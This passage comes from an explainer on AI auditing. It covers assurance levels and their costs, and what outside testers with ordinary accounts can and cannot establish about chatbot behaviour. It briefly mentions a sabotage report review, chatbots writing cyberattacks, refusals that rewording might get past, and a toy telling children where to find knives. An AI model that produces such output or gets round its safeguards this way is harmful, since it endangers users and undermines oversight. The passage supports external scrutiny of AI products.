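They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they counted METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits and thought AAL-4 was not yet feasible.

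Assessment without cooperation falls below AAL-1 too, because even that level requires non-public information. But an AAL-1 auditor accepts much of what the company says without checking it, while an uninvited tester can report what the product did. On a narrow question about the product's behavior, the uninvited tester may well have stronger evidence.

### Claims an ordinary account can support

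One recorded conversation is enough to show that a product can do something. If a chatbot writes a working cyberattack, it has the ability and its safeguards failed to stop it. If it refuses, the tester learns something about the safeguards but very little about the ability, because the chatbot might still write the attack if the request were reworded or the model were fine-tuned.

With a good sample, a tester can estimate how often a product fails in a defined use, provided the failure isn't too rare. The tester can also compare products, languages, dates or groups of users, and check a developer's public promises about behavior. For example, a company that advertises a toy as safe for young children can't easily dismiss a recording of the toy explaining where to find knives.

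Testers with only an ordinary account can't rule out rare or hidden failures, or determine what the model could do without safeguards or why it behaves as it does. They also can't confirm that the developer stores its weights securely, trained on lawful data, followed its own safety policy, or controls the models it hasn't released.
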